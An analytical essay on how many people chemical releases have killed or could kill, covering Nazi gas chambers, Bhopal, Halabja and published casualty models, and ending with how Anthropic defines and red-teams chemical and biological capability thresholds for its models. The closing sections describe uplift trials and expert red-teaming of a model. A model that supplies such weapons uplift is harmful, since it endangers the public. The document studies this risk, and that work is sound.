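The gas deaths counted so far, from the First World War, the Iran–Iraq War, Halabja, Japan and Syria, total roughly 100,000, about nine-tenths of them from 1915–18. Nazi Germany murdered many times that number with gas, but lists of chemical attacks usually leave out those deaths. They also usually leave out what was probably the deadliest single release of a toxic gas, which happened in peacetime at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

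### Why the lists leave them out

Researchers who list chemical attacks generally look for a weapon that struck a particular place at a particular time. GPPi's dataset on Syria, for example, defines an attack by where and when the munitions landed. A camp that killed people for months doesn't fit that format. Military historians leave out the gas chambers because they write about what gas did in battle. Simon Jones is right that armies kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that gas killed few people in that war.

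The Chemical Weapons Convention was written decades after the camps, but its definition would cover the carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide used in the Nazi gas chambers, because it includes any toxic chemical intended to kill people. Some writers on AI policy may already be counting these deaths without saying so. Chaudhry and Klein refer to "millions of casualties in both world wars", which is hard to explain otherwise, since the usual total for gas casualties in the First World War is about 1.3 million.

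Bhopal falls outside the definition because the plant kept its chemicals to make pesticide, which the treaty allows. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant's owner, has blamed sabotage. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) notes that many independent sources have challenged that account. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former employees of causing death by negligence.

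### The gas chambers and gas vans

The Nazis first used poison gas for mass murder in December 1939, when an SS unit killed Polish psychiatric patients, according to Yad Vashem's *Gas Chambers*. By August 1941 they had murdered about 70,000 Germans in "euthanasia" centres set up to kill people with disabilities and chronic illnesses. That is at least fourteen times the number who died at Halabja.

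The Nazis then built five killing centres to murder Jews. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* estimates that about 2.7 million Jews died there: roughly 1,000,000 at Auschwitz, 925,000 at Treblinka, 435,000 at Belzec, at least 167,000 at Sobibor and at least 152,000 at Chełmno, where the killers used gas vans.

Not all of these people died by gas. The Auschwitz figure includes prisoners killed by other means, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the SS and police also shot people at the killing centres. But the figure of 2.7 million excludes the "euthanasia" victims, non-Jewish victims and people gassed at smaller sites, such as the 2,300 or more at Ravensbrück listed in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gassing Victims in the Holocaust*. The museum's *Gassing Operations* describes the total killed by gas only as "millions", the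 vast majority of them Jews.

Estimates for individual camps still differ. For Chełmno, the Kupferberg Holocaust Center's *Extermination Camps* gives more than 172,000 dead, including Poles, Roma and Sinti as well as Jews, which may explain part of the gap. The National WWII Museum's *The Chełmno Death Camp* gives a combined toll of nearly 1.7 million for Treblinka, Belzec and Sobibor, about 10% above the sum of the figures given earlier for those camps.

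Historians estimate how many Jews the Nazis killed either by adding up the victims at each site or by comparing pre-war censuses with the number of survivors in 1945, as the University of Oregon's *Killing Centers* explains. The site counts are unusually good for the killing centres because the Nazis documented the transports and gassings there better than most of their other crimes. The uncertainty is small compared with that over Ypres or Halabja. It doesn't affect the comparison with the attack record, because the killing centres account for more than twenty times as many deaths as all the attacks described so far.

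The Nazis held their victims captive in enclosed spaces, so the limits on an open-air release did not apply and almost nobody survived. At Ypres, by contrast, the wind thinned the gas and most of the soldiers ran, and in Tokyo passengers left the trains and reached good hospitals. The Nazis also repeated the killing for years. Treblinka, Belzec and Sobibor operated between March 1942 and November 1943, and deaths there averaged at least 2,500 a day over those twenty months, roughly the toll of Halabja every day or two.

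A limit on how many people one release can kill therefore does not limit how many a state can kill among those under its control. The bounded-harm argument's second premise still holds, because it concerns the toll of each attack. But people often shorten it to the false claim that chemical weapons have never killed on a vast scale.

It is harder to say how much of the killing depended on gas. The Nazis and their collaborators shot about 2 million Jews in more than 1,500 cities, towns and villages. According to Yad Vashem, the mass shootings had been going on for several months in 1941 before the Nazis turned to gas. They could evidently kill millions without gas, though it may have made the murders faster or easier.

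### How many died in Bhopal

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticide, leaked from a plant in Bhopal while most of the city slept. Many of the dead lived in a poor settlement beside the plant. The city had too few doctors and hospital beds, and medical staff didn't know which gas had leaked.

The first official count was 1,754 dead. A year later K. N. Pradhan, the member of parliament for Bhopal, complained that officials had left out everyone who died after December 1984, and put the true number at more than 2,500 (*Delay in rehabilitating and providing adequate compensation to the victims*, 1985, a record of the debate in the Lok Sabha, India's lower house). Another official figure for the immediate deaths is 2,259. The later official figures come from court cases over compensation. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India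 v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) sets out those cases.

Independent estimates are mostly much higher. The Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity, collects rival figures in *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, including an Amnesty International estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 deaths in the first three days. Amnesty International's *Environmental racism enabled forty years of injustice for survivors of Bhopal* (2024) puts total deaths at 22,000 or more. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of up to 30,000.

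| Source of the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First official count | 1,754 | Deaths up to December 1984 |
| Indian government, by 1988 | 2,660 | Deaths reported in court |
| 1989 settlement | 3,000 | An assumption used to set compensation |
| Indian government, 2010 | 5,295 | Death claims that officials accepted |
| Indian government, October 2022 | 5,479 | The same, updated |
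| Broughton | 3,800 | Immediate deaths |
| Amnesty International, 2004 | 7,000–10,000 | First three days |
| Amnesty International, 2024 | At least 22,000 | All deaths |
| Bhopal Medical Appeal | More than 25,000 | All deaths |
| McCord and colleagues | Up to 30,000 | All deaths, from earlier work |

Some writers also give about 15,000 as an official toll. Broughton, for instance, reports that by October 2003 the authorities had compensated 15,310 survivors of people killed. A government answer to parliament, the Lok Sabha's *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Victims* (2010), lists payments for 5,295 deaths and for another 10,047 cases that families had filed as deaths but officials had accepted only as injuries, a total of 15,342. The 15,000 figure therefore probably counts every death claim that led to compensation, although officials accepted that the gas had killed someone in only about a third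 of those cases.

### Why the figures diverge

Nobody kept a proper record of the deaths at the time. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal, Amnesty found no sign that the Indian government had tried systematically to record gas deaths in the following twenty years. People cremated or buried the dead in large groups, and army trucks took many bodies to mass graves or the river. Estimates for the first days therefore rely on burial grounds, truck drivers' accounts, and the 10,000 shrouds made for Hindu victims. This evidence suggests a toll well above 1,754, but it can't establish an exact number because, for example, some of the shrouds may not have been used.

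Pradhan told parliament that 300,000 to 400,000 people fled the city that night. Some must have died elsewhere, and others never came back. Where a whole family died, there was often nobody left to file a claim. These gaps make the official total too low, although fraud inflated it, at least at first. Another member of parliament said in the 1985 debate that 400 or 500 of the roughly 1,300 families compensated for a death had used false names.

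Deaths in later years are the biggest source of disagreement. Officials counted a death only when they accepted a claim that the gas had caused it, which is hard to prove for someone who dies of lung disease ten years later. Amnesty extrapolated from Indian Council of Medical Research figures to estimate about 15,000 deaths between 1985 and 2003. Its current total of 22,000 seems to be the sum of that estimate and 7,000 early deaths, the bottom of its range. This method can include deaths that no family could prove, but the result depends on how well the research data represent everyone exposed. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* notes that nobody measured people's exposure early on, and that a large part of the exposed population left for good.

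Money and blame also affect the figures. The Indian government opposed reopening the settlement in 2007, then asked the Supreme Court in 2010 for more money, arguing that the settlement had undercounted the victims. The Court rejected the request in 2023 without deciding how many people had died. News reports still use the government's total. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives "at least 5,479", which works as a minimum. The true number is probably a good deal higher, but the evidence for 20,000 or more is much weaker.

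### Exposed, injured and compensated

The usual figure for people exposed is more than 500,000, out of a population of about 900,000. It depends heavily on where officials drew the boundary of the affected area. Pradhan complained that officials at first surveyed only eleven of the city's wards. They later recognised 36 as affected. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that about 500,000 people received monthly relief payments because they lived in those 36 wards. So the figure partly reflects where people lived, and some of those counted may have breathed in very little gas.

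The number of people compensated is similar. People filed more than a million claims, and by October 2022 the government listed 573,485 awards, 527,727 of them for minor injuries. The Supreme Court of India noted that people had also received payments for "mere presence" in the affected areas. Union Carbide's lawyer argued that the number of minor injuries had grown because the government chose to compensate more people. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the payments for presence support his argument.

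The serious injuries are a better basis for comparison with attacks. The government accepted 5,125 cases of permanent disability, 34,343 of temporary disability and 23 of the utmost severity, a total of 39,491. With 5,479 deaths, the fatality ratio is about 12% if only these injuries are counted and about 1% if minor injuries are included.

Even 39,491 may be too low. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a 2008 state government plan put the number of survivors with chronic breathing disorders alone at 100,000. McCord and colleagues suggest that the harm also reached further than previously thought. They compared people by year of birth and distance from the plant, and found that men who were in the womb during the leak and lived within 100 kilometres of Bhopal had about eight times the cancer risk of other men.

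That last finding needs caution because only 17 of the 7,031 men in the survey reported having cancer, so a few cases could change the result greatly. The 100-kilometre boundary is based partly on a fall in the share of babies who were boys, from 64% to 60%. But the normal share is about 51%, so the sample was probably unusual to begin with.

### Do these deaths belong in the comparison?

Whether Bhopal was worse than any recorded chemical attack depends partly on what one counts. The official figures for immediate deaths and Broughton's 3,800 are no higher than the usual range for Halabja, 3,200 to 5,000. The government's current total of 5,479 is higher, but it includes people who died later, and most counts for Halabja do not. The gap is clearer when injuries are included, since Bhopal killed or seriously injured about 45,000 people by the government's own figures, while even the Kurdish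 doctors' high estimate for Halabja is 20,000 injured. Chemicals in industrial storage can therefore do more harm in one night than any chemical attack on record.

Someone who accepts the bounded-harm argument could reply that neither case is the kind of attack that AI misuse policy is meant to prevent. Developers mostly worry that their models will help individuals or small groups who lack expertise. The Nazis had a state and a chemical industry, and Bhopal was an industrial disaster.

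This reply mostly succeeds for the gas chambers. The Nazis were able to murder millions of people because they controlled the victims, and better advice about chemistry would not give a terrorist group that control. The gas chambers are therefore weak evidence of how many people a group like Aum Shinrikyo could kill. But they weaken Anthropic's point that a campaign of smaller attacks would give the authorities time to notice, because that point assumes the authorities want to stop the killing. In Nazi Germany, and later in Iraq and Syria, the authorities were carrying it out. The reply holds only as long as AI policy is concerned with private groups and not with governments.

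The reply works less well for Bhopal. An accident provides almost no evidence of how often attackers would succeed, so it is little use under an expected-harm rule. But a gas is just as poisonous when released by accident, so an estimate of the casualty ceiling should include Bhopal. A worst-case rule would then have to allow for about 45,000 people killed or seriously injured, and possibly far more. Bhopal is also consistent with a ceiling, since the poisoning was not contagious. Even 30,000 deaths would be less than 1% of the lowest COVID-19 estimate that Anthropic quotes.

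## Why a chemical release has a limit

The table below compares the main attacks described so far. A full list would show a lower typical death toll, because most chemical attacks in Syria and Iraqi Kurdistan killed few people or nobody.

| Attack | Deaths | Injured | Attacker | Were the victims protected? | How good is the count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, April 1915 | Perhaps 800–1,400 | About 4,000 | German army | No | Poor: the Allies had lost the ground |
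| Bolimów, May 1915 | At least 1,101–1,183 | About 7,800 | German army | Poorly | Fair: early medical returns, missing later deaths |
| Ypres, July 1917 | 95 | About 2,050 | German army | Masks, but bare skin | Good: records from medical posts |
| Armentières, July 1917 | 86 | 589 | German army | Mostly not | Fair: exact figures, but officials often missed civilians |
| Sardasht, June 1987 | About 130 | Unclear; some 8,000 exposed | Iraqi air force | No | Uncertain: usual figures, method unclear |
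| Halabja, March 1988 | 3,200–5,000 | 7,000–20,000 | Iraqi air force | No | Mixed: names support only the lower figure |
| Matsumoto, June 1994 | 8 | About 590 | Aum Shinrikyo | No | Good |
| Tokyo, March 1995 | 13 or 14 | 1,000–6,200 | Aum Shinrikyo | No | Very good for deaths; injuries depend on the definition |
| Ghouta, August 2013 | At least 1,144 | About 5,900 | Syrian government | No | Good as a minimum: a list of names |
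| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | At most 109 | – | Syrian government | No | Fair: inferred from a total for the province |
| Douma, April 2018 | At least 43 | Hundreds | Syrian government | No | Fair: a minimum |

A state carried out each of the four attacks that killed more than a thousand people, and the victims had poor protection or none. But states also carried out the attacks at Armentières and Douma, so having an army or an air force did not guarantee a high death toll.

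The death counts are most reliable for the two smallest attacks, both in Japan, and much less reliable for the largest, at Halabja. But even the highest press figure for Halabja was 7,000, so no plausible correction would raise the toll of any of these attacks far beyond a few thousand. The tolls still differ by a factor of several hundred. With that much variation, the record can't show how much worse an attack could have been, which depends on how poisons spread.

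### Dose, dilution and area

A poison harms people only if enough of it reaches them, and the air thins it out as it travels. The fourteen experts behind the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) describe a toxic cloud as travelling until its concentration falls below a harmful level. A given quantity of agent can therefore deliver a lethal dose over only a limited area, and it can't kill more people than are in that area:

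deaths ≤ area receiving a lethal dose × people per square kilometre

If a release gave a lethal dose across half a square kilometre of a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it could kill at most 2,500 people.

In his 1991 article *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Fetter estimates the area affected per tonne of agent. On that scaling, twice as much agent harms people over roughly twice the area. The limit therefore depends on the quantity of agent, and there is no single limit for all chemical weapons. An air force with a hundred times as much agent as a small group could do roughly a hundred times as much harm, if enough people were in the affected area.

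People inhale very little of the chemical agent an attacker releases. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report for the US Congress, notes that a few milligrams of some agents can kill. A ton contains hundreds of millions of such doses, yet the armies of the First World War used more than a ton of gas for each death. Their gases were less toxic and many of the soldiers had masks, but those differences explain only a small part of the gap.

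A chemical release can sometimes cause harm beyond the edge of the cloud, despite dilution. The United Nations experts warned that long-lasting chemicals could reach people hundreds of kilometres away through water, citing the insecticide DDT, which had spread around the globe.

### How contagion differs

The quantity released does not limit the toll of a contagious disease. Suppose an attack infects 100 people and each patient infects two others. The tenth round of transmission brings 102,400 new cases without any further release, for a total of 204,700 including the original 100.

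If a release infects 100 people and each patient infects R others, round n brings 100 × Rⁿ new cases. When R is 2, the size of the original release matters little, because infecting 200 people at the start instead of 100 puts the epidemic only one round ahead. The value of R matters much more. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − R), which is 500 people when R is 0.8. A disease that spreads poorly therefore has a limit too, though it is higher than the number first infected.

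Real epidemics shrink once R falls below 1. If each patient would infect two people on average, but half of those people are already immune, R drops from 2 to 1 and the outbreak stops growing. People become immune by recovering from the disease or being vaccinated. Isolating patients, tracing their contacts and staying at home reduce R further.

The United Nations experts gave two examples of cities that stopped smallpox this way. In New York in 1947, one patient started an outbreak in which 12 people fell ill and two died, and the city revaccinated more than five million people within a month. In Moscow in 1960, one patient started an outbreak of 46 cases, three of them fatal. Some 5,500 teams vaccinated more than six million people within a week, and doctors kept 9,000 contacts under supervision. Both cities had an effective vaccine ready and could deliver it to millions of people quickly,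 but a city facing a new disease might have no vaccine.

A contagious disease can also infect many people while killing few of them. The experts estimated that the 1957 influenza pandemic made about 2.5 million of Czechoslovakia's 14 million people ill. About 0.2 in every thousand patients died, or roughly 500 people, which is less than half the death toll of the sarin attack on Ghouta. The third premise of the bounded-harm argument is right that the initial release doesn't cap the toll of a contagious agent, but that doesn't mean every contagious agent would kill more people than a chemical attack.

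Military planners have had reasons to avoid contagious agents. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that most of the germs governments considered for warfare multiply inside the infected person but do not spread to others. A contagious disease might work too slowly to affect a battle, infect the attacker's own people, or reach countries that had no part in the war. The Office adds that terrorists acting in secret might not care about these drawbacks. This history affects the published estimates, because the two studies that compare specific agents use anthrax as their biological example and neither models an epidemic.

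### Three published comparisons

In one scenario, the United Nations experts imagined a surprise nerve gas attack on a town of 80,000 people. They estimated 40,000 casualties, half of them fatal. With ideal shelters, masks and warning, deaths might fall to 2,000, but they thought it inconceivable that any town would achieve that. The scenario assumes enough agent to cover the whole town, so the result depends on the size of the town they chose.

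The experts also compared what a single strategic bomber could do to unprotected people with each type of weapon. They estimated that a nerve agent could affect up to 60 square kilometres, a one-megaton nuclear bomb up to 300, and a biological weapon up to 100,000, about the size of Iceland. Within the affected area, the nerve agent would kill 50% of people and the nuclear bomb 90%. The biological weapon would kill 25% if nobody received treatment.

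The experts did not convert these areas into deaths. At their figure of 5,000 people per square kilometre for a modern city, killing half the people in 60 square kilometres would mean 150,000 deaths. This is a rough upper figure, since they called their assumptions "rather artificial" and ignored the environment. It also doesn't quite match their other scenario, in which a nerve agent killed a quarter of the town.

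Fetter modelled the toll of one missile hitting a large, thinly populated city (3,000 people per square kilometre), with and without civil defence such as masks, shelters and training. He assumed that civil defence would cut deaths by a factor of ten for chemical and biological weapons and by half for nuclear and conventional ones. He thought casualties could be up to ten times higher in a crowded city such as Cairo.

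The Office of Technology Assessment compared delivery by missile and by aircraft, assuming a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre. Its analysts also assumed that the number of people who survived inside the lethal area would roughly equal the number who died outside it. They described their assumptions as "somewhat arbitrary" but thought the results useful for comparing weapons.

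| Scenario | Deaths from a nerve agent | Deaths from anthrax | Deaths from a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations: a town of 80,000 | 2,000–20,000 | – | – |
| Fetter: one missile, no civil defence | 200–3,000 | 20,000–80,000 | 40,000 |
| Fetter: one missile, with civil defence | 20–300 | 2,000–8,000 | 20,000 |
| Office of Technology Assessment: one missile | 60–200 | 30,000–100,000 | 23,000–80,000 (atomic); 570,000–1.9 million (hydrogen) |
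| Office of Technology Assessment: one aircraft | 300–8,000 | 130,000–3 million | – |

The estimates agree least about chemical weapons. The two missile studies assume the same load of the same nerve agent, so their results should be close at the same population density. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, the Office of Technology Assessment estimates 60 deaths and Fetter estimates 200 to 3,000, three to fifty times as many. One reason is that Fetter tried a range of circumstances while the Office tried only one for its missile, but even his lowest figure is well above the Office's. The studies are closer on anthrax, with 30,000 deaths in one and 20,000 to 80,000 in the other.

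The same Office of Technology Assessment report also includes a higher estimate of deaths from a chemical attack, in a table adapted from a book by the defence analyst Victor Utgoff. He estimated that eight fighter-bombers could kill about 125,000 unprotected civilians in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. That is nearly 16,000 deaths per aircraft, about twice the highest figure from the office's own model.

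Later summaries have sometimes dropped the upper end of these ranges. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons*, a handout based on the Office of Technology Assessment's report, gives 400 to 800 deaths for an aircraft carrying sarin. Those numbers come from one of the report's three cases. The highest estimate in the report is 8,000 deaths, ten times the handout's maximum.

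### Where anthrax belongs

Anthrax is not normally contagious, so the harm from releasing it is limited, as it is with sarin. The United Nations experts called an attack with a non-contagious germ a "once-for-all disaster".

The limit for anthrax is still far higher than for a nerve agent. In the two studies that modelled both, anthrax killed from about 25 to well over 1,000 times as many people, with only a tenth as much agent by weight. Fetter calculated that, kilogram for kilogram, anthrax produces lethal concentrations over an area about a thousand times larger than sarin does. A very small dose can kill because the bacteria multiply inside the body. The highest estimate for an anthrax attack by a single aircraft is three million deaths, more than the highest estimate for a hydrogen bomb.

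Enemark objects to these anthrax figures. He quotes the admission that the assumptions were somewhat arbitrary and complains that officials and academics usually omit it when they cite the results. He is just as sceptical of a 1970 World Health Organization estimate that one aircraft releasing anthrax over a city of five million could cause 250,000 casualties, including 100,000 deaths if nobody received treatment. The US defence secretary, William Cohen, went further in 1997, when he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

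Past experience with anthrax offers little support for numbers this large. An accidental release from a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed around 70 people, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in the early 1990s and failed so completely that the attempts became known only when its members went on trial. Chemical weapons have killed far more people than anthrax has.

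The low tolls don't refute the estimates, though, because neither the accident nor the letters resembled the scenarios. The anthrax figures depend almost entirely on modelling, so the exact totals deserve little confidence. The ranking of anthrax far above sarin is much firmer, because it depends mainly on how small a dose of each can kill, which scientists have tested on animals.

If the ranking is right, the quantity released limits the harm from both sarin and anthrax, but not from smallpox, so some biological weapons have a limit just as chemical ones do. Someone who wanted less precaution for every weapon with a limit would have to include anthrax, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people by these estimates, and few people would accept that. It must therefore also matter how high the limit is, which is uncertain for chemical weapons.

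### Modelled and recorded tolls

Chemical weapons have a longer record of real attacks to compare with the models. Halabja's 3,200 to 5,000 deaths fall within the Office of Technology Assessment's range for one aircraft, but Iraq sent several aircraft over several hours, so the deaths per aircraft were below the top of the range. The attack killed about 5% to 8% of the people in the town, compared with a quarter of the population in the United Nations experts' scenario.

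The models probably overstate typical tolls, since they generally assume that everyone in the affected area is unprotected and that the attack goes as planned. At Halabja many people fled, and in Tokyo the passengers got off the trains. An attacker may also use less agent than the models assume, or put it in the wrong place. But the Bhopal release, which was an accident, killed at least 5,479 people by the Indian government's count.

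The largest modelled death tolls are still far higher than any in the record. Utgoff's estimate of 125,000 is 25 times the top of the usual range for Halabja, and the 150,000 derived from the bomber comparison is 30 times that top figure. Both estimates assume that a state's air force attacks a densely populated city with no protection. Enemark points out that nobody has used chemical weapons on a large scale against a city, so such estimates have never been tested directly. He thinks protective equipment and evacuation would reduce the harm, but he also cites the analyst Thomas McNaugher, who expected chemical weapons to do more damage in cities than on the battlefield.

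The first premise of the bounded-harm argument, that physical limits cap the harm from a chemical release, is therefore true. The second premise, that past attacks have killed at most a few thousand people each, is also true. But together they do not show that the casualty ceiling is a few thousand. Published estimates for a single missile or aircraft range from dozens of deaths to tens of thousands, and the figure derived from the bomber comparison is 150,000. These figures count only deaths, so the ceilings for total casualties would be higher.

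### The dispute over "weapons of mass destruction"

Arms-control writers have used such comparisons to argue about whether chemical weapons belong among the "weapons of mass destruction". According to Enemark, a United Nations commission included "lethal chemical and biological weapons" in its 1948 definition of the term. By 2006 a survey had found more than 40 definitions in use. American criminal law defines the term so broadly that a court convicted Timothy McVeigh of using a weapon of mass destruction for the truck bomb he set off in Oklahoma City in 1995.

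Critics of the label argue that chemical weapons don't kill enough people to deserve it. Panofsky considered them many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons, weight for weight, and suggested calling them "weapons of terror" instead. Zimmerman thought that chemical weapons would generally be "mere nuisances" compared with an advanced biological agent or a crude atomic bomb. Gert Harigel of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Slate, called the term misleading because people can partly protect themselves against chemical and biological weapons, but not against nuclear ones.

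The Office of Technology Assessment conceded that attackers would need great quantities of chemical weapons to approach the lethality of nuclear or biological ones. Enemark replies that this is also true of conventional weapons, since a single night of firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945. If a weapon counts as a weapon of mass destruction because enough of it can kill on that scale, incendiary bombs should count too.

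His argument shows that chemical weapons are not unique, but it omits the difference between one chemical warhead and one conventional warhead. Fetter estimated that a missile carrying high explosive would kill about five people in his city, while the same missile carrying sarin would kill 200 to 3,000. He didn't regard chemical weapons as a "poor man's atom bomb", since a Hiroshima-sized nuclear weapon would kill 10 to 2,000 times as many people. In his view, whether chemical weapons cause mass destruction depends on how well a population has prepared and how many deaths a country will tolerate.

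Fetter and the Office of Technology Assessment disagree about how deadly chemical weapons are to people who have prepared for them. The Office of Technology Assessment says they are less lethal than conventional explosives against well-protected troops or civilians. Fetter thought they would still be deadlier. He calculated that civil defence would have to prevent 99% of deaths to make a chemical missile no worse than an explosive one, and he doubted it could prevent much more than 90%. Good masks greatly reduced deaths among soldiers in the First World War, which supports the Office of Technology Assessment's view about troops. Fetter is more convincing about civilians, because few cities have ever given residents masks and taught people to use them.

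Both sides in the dispute think the term "weapons of mass destruction" has affected policy. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of "WMD"*, explained that the Carnegie Endowment would stop using the term in its book on proliferation because it confused officials and the public and justified policies that a more accurate assessment would not support. The main example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Enemark argues that American officials used the term to merge the likely threat of Iraqi chemical weapons with the much graver threat of nuclear weapons, for which there was no evidence. After the invasion, a CIA report on Iraq's weapons noted that a single chemical artillery shell would not count as a weapon of mass destruction because it could do only limited damage.

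The label may also make chemical weapons more attractive to governments. In 2004 Bashar al-Assad said Syria would destroy its chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear ones. Enemark observes that nuclear powers would see this as a poor bargain, but that it sounds reasonable if all three are the same kind of weapon.

People who defend calling chemical weapons "weapons of mass destruction" don't generally claim that they kill as many people as nuclear weapons. U Thant, the UN secretary-general, acknowledged in his foreword to the 1969 report that nuclear weapons were far more destructive. He still called chemical and biological weapons "weapons of mass destruction regarded with universal horror", and thought they might be more dangerous in some respects because almost any country could afford them. The Office of Technology Assessment also cited widespread revulsion,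 along with large-scale and indiscriminate harm to civilians, as reasons for its special concern about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* argues that the category has practical value. The treaties that ban weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the seabed use the term without defining it narrowly, so they could cover new weapons. The usual alternative, CBRN, groups weapons by how they work, so it puts acid thrown by a criminal in the same category as a government's chemical arsenal.

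Kallenborn also disputes the claim that the public fears chemical weapons only because the label "weapons of mass destruction" associates them with nuclear ones. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17% of Americans supported military intervention in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. The question was specifically about chemical weapons, so the label can't have produced the answer directly, though decades of hearing it could have shaped how people imagined a chemical attack. The poll shows that people treat chemical weapons as exceptional, but it doesn't measure how many deaths they expect.

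The critics have the better case on the numbers, since no chemical estimate here comes close to those for a hydrogen bomb. But their case supports the bounded-harm argument less than it might appear to, because they were mostly comparing chemical and nuclear weapons held by states, and much of their reassurance depended on people having masks, shelters and warning. Panofsky wanted chemical weapons out of the category but still called them a "clear danger" as a terrorist tool against civilians.

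## How AI developers and lawmakers treat chemical and biological capability

AI developers and lawmakers mostly put chemical and biological weapons under the same written threshold, much as the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" grouped them together. In practice, developers test for and guard against the two dangers quite differently. The difference is easiest to see at Anthropic because it publishes a lot about its tests.

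### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to acquire and use known weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers novel weapons and better-resourced attackers. Anthropic used to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. It explained in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had narrowed its focus because knowledge can speed up chemical and biological weapons development much more than radiological or nuclear work, where the main obstacle for attackers is getting materials.

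Neither threshold includes a number of deaths. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A strict reading would exclude every chemical attack on record, including Halabja. Anthropic evidently doesn't read CB-1 that strictly, since the threshold names chemical weapons and the company's testers have examined chemical attacks with tolls in the thousands.

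Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the definition of CB-2 then in force. A model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to acquire and use weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

No recorded chemical attack comes close to that. Even the highest modelled toll discussed earlier, the 150,000 deaths derived from the United Nations experts' bomber comparison, is about a fiftieth of the lowest COVID-19 estimate Anthropic quotes. CB-2 covered both chemical and biological weapons, but in practice only a biological weapon could have met it.

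Anthropic soon changed the wording, though for other reasons. In its April system card, it conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. Anthropic's version history (2026) dates the revised threshold to 26 May.

A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. According to Anthropic, that means a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

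The revision changed the kind of help that counts much more than the scale of harm. The main text now refers only to "potential for catastrophic harm", which a large nerve agent attack might satisfy, but a footnote specifies consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Even without the earlier words "far beyond", the worst chemical attack falls short of this threshold by a factor of more than a thousand. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 gives the new definition without the footnote, so someone who read only the card could easily think a chemical attack on the scale of Halabja would count.

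Critics have focused on whether the new wording is too lenient. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which suggests it might have crossed the old threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic took a similar position in its August 2026 Risk Report, that its models may provide significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic now considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other routes to a novel weapon. This dispute makes little difference for chemical weapons, because the comparison with COVID-19 excludes them under either wording.

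### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview covered biology far more thoroughly than chemistry. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, tried to use the model to plan biological attacks. In a separate trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. In another trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe with the model's help, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

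Anthropic also ran five automated biology tests. They included two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.94, both above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, the model designed RNA sequences, a task that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had also given to 57 people.

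Anthropic asked two experts in defence against chemical weapons to question the model about known and novel agents. It reports the result in one sentence, saying that their findings "mirror those of our biology red teamers" (testers who play the part of an attacker). It gives no separate scores for chemistry, and it ran no chemical trial with non-experts and no automated chemical test.

Only two of the experts were chemists, so their ratings could hardly have affected the formal result. Experts rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated a score of 4 from at least a third of them, and no fewer than three people, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. The two chemists could not have reached that minimum on their own. For CB-1, the sign was a median of 2 or more, and two people among a dozen or more can barely move a median.

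In one respect, the exercise was more sensitive to chemical danger than the thresholds are. Biologists considered events significantly worse than COVID-19, while chemists considered events worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks, which Anthropic puts at "more than 3,000 casualties". A chemical scenario could therefore count with a toll more than two thousand times smaller than a biological scenario needed.

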